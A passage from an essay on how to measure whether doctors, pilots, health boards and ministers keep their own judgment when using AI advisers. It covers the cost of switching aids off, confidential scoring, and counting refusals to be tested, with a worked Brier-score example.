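Switching off an aid can also harm people who never agreed to the test. If polyp-detecting software raises detection by 8 percentage points, as the randomised trials suggest on average, then doctors doing 648 colonoscopies without it would miss adenomas in about 52 more patients. If the software adds nothing, as some studies in ordinary practice suggest, the test does not cause this harm. A clinic can justify turning the software off on random days while doctors are unsure whether it helps, but this becomes harder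 as the evidence for a benefit improves. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators partly to avoid such harm, although Advani calls simulators "very forgiving" and thinks pilots also need practice in real conditions.

A health board can do most of its testing on practice cases, which harm nobody. For real decisions, members can record what they would do alone, then consult the adviser before anything takes effect. The only effect on the public is a short delay. But members may think less carefully if they know help is coming, as people searching artificial mammograms did when they expected software to mark the images later. Examiners should treat the recorded answers as extra evidence and rely mainly on sessions where no help will follow.

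The test sessions may themselves keep members in practice. The board would welcome this, because it wants to preserve the skill, whether the tests or the adviser preserve it. But the practice would make it harder to tell how the adviser affects boards that are never tested, since the audited board would do better than they do. A large study could test some boards every six months and others only at the beginning and end. If the regularly tested boards did better in the final session, the tests would have helped to preserve the skill, or at least made people better at taking tests. The comparison board must also take every test, or the health board will have had more practice.

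The hardest problem is a principal who refuses to be tested. A pilot can't refuse, because the rules forbid an airline to use her until she has completed her check, but a head of government has no employer who can ground her, and her opponents could use a bad score against her. The best time to get her agreement is before she has the adviser. A parliament could make regular tests a condition of paying for the adviser, and specify in advance who will see the results.

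Confidentiality would make refusal less likely. Examiners could give each board member her own score in private and publish only the average, much as airlines remove pilots' names from their performance data. This doesn't work for a single minister, since the average would be her score. She might accept a test of her whole department instead, or let the examiners report only whether she met a standard she had agreed to beforehand.

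If some members still refuse, the examiners should publish how many, because the refusers may have lost the most skill. Suppose nine of the twelve members take the test and their Brier scores have worsened by an average of 0.02 relative to the comparison board, which is below the level at which the board agreed to act. If the other three members' scores have each worsened by 0.10, the average for the whole board is (9 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.10)/12 = 0.04, which is above that level. The board could agree at the start to count every refusal as a worsening of 0.10, so that nobody could improve the result by staying away.
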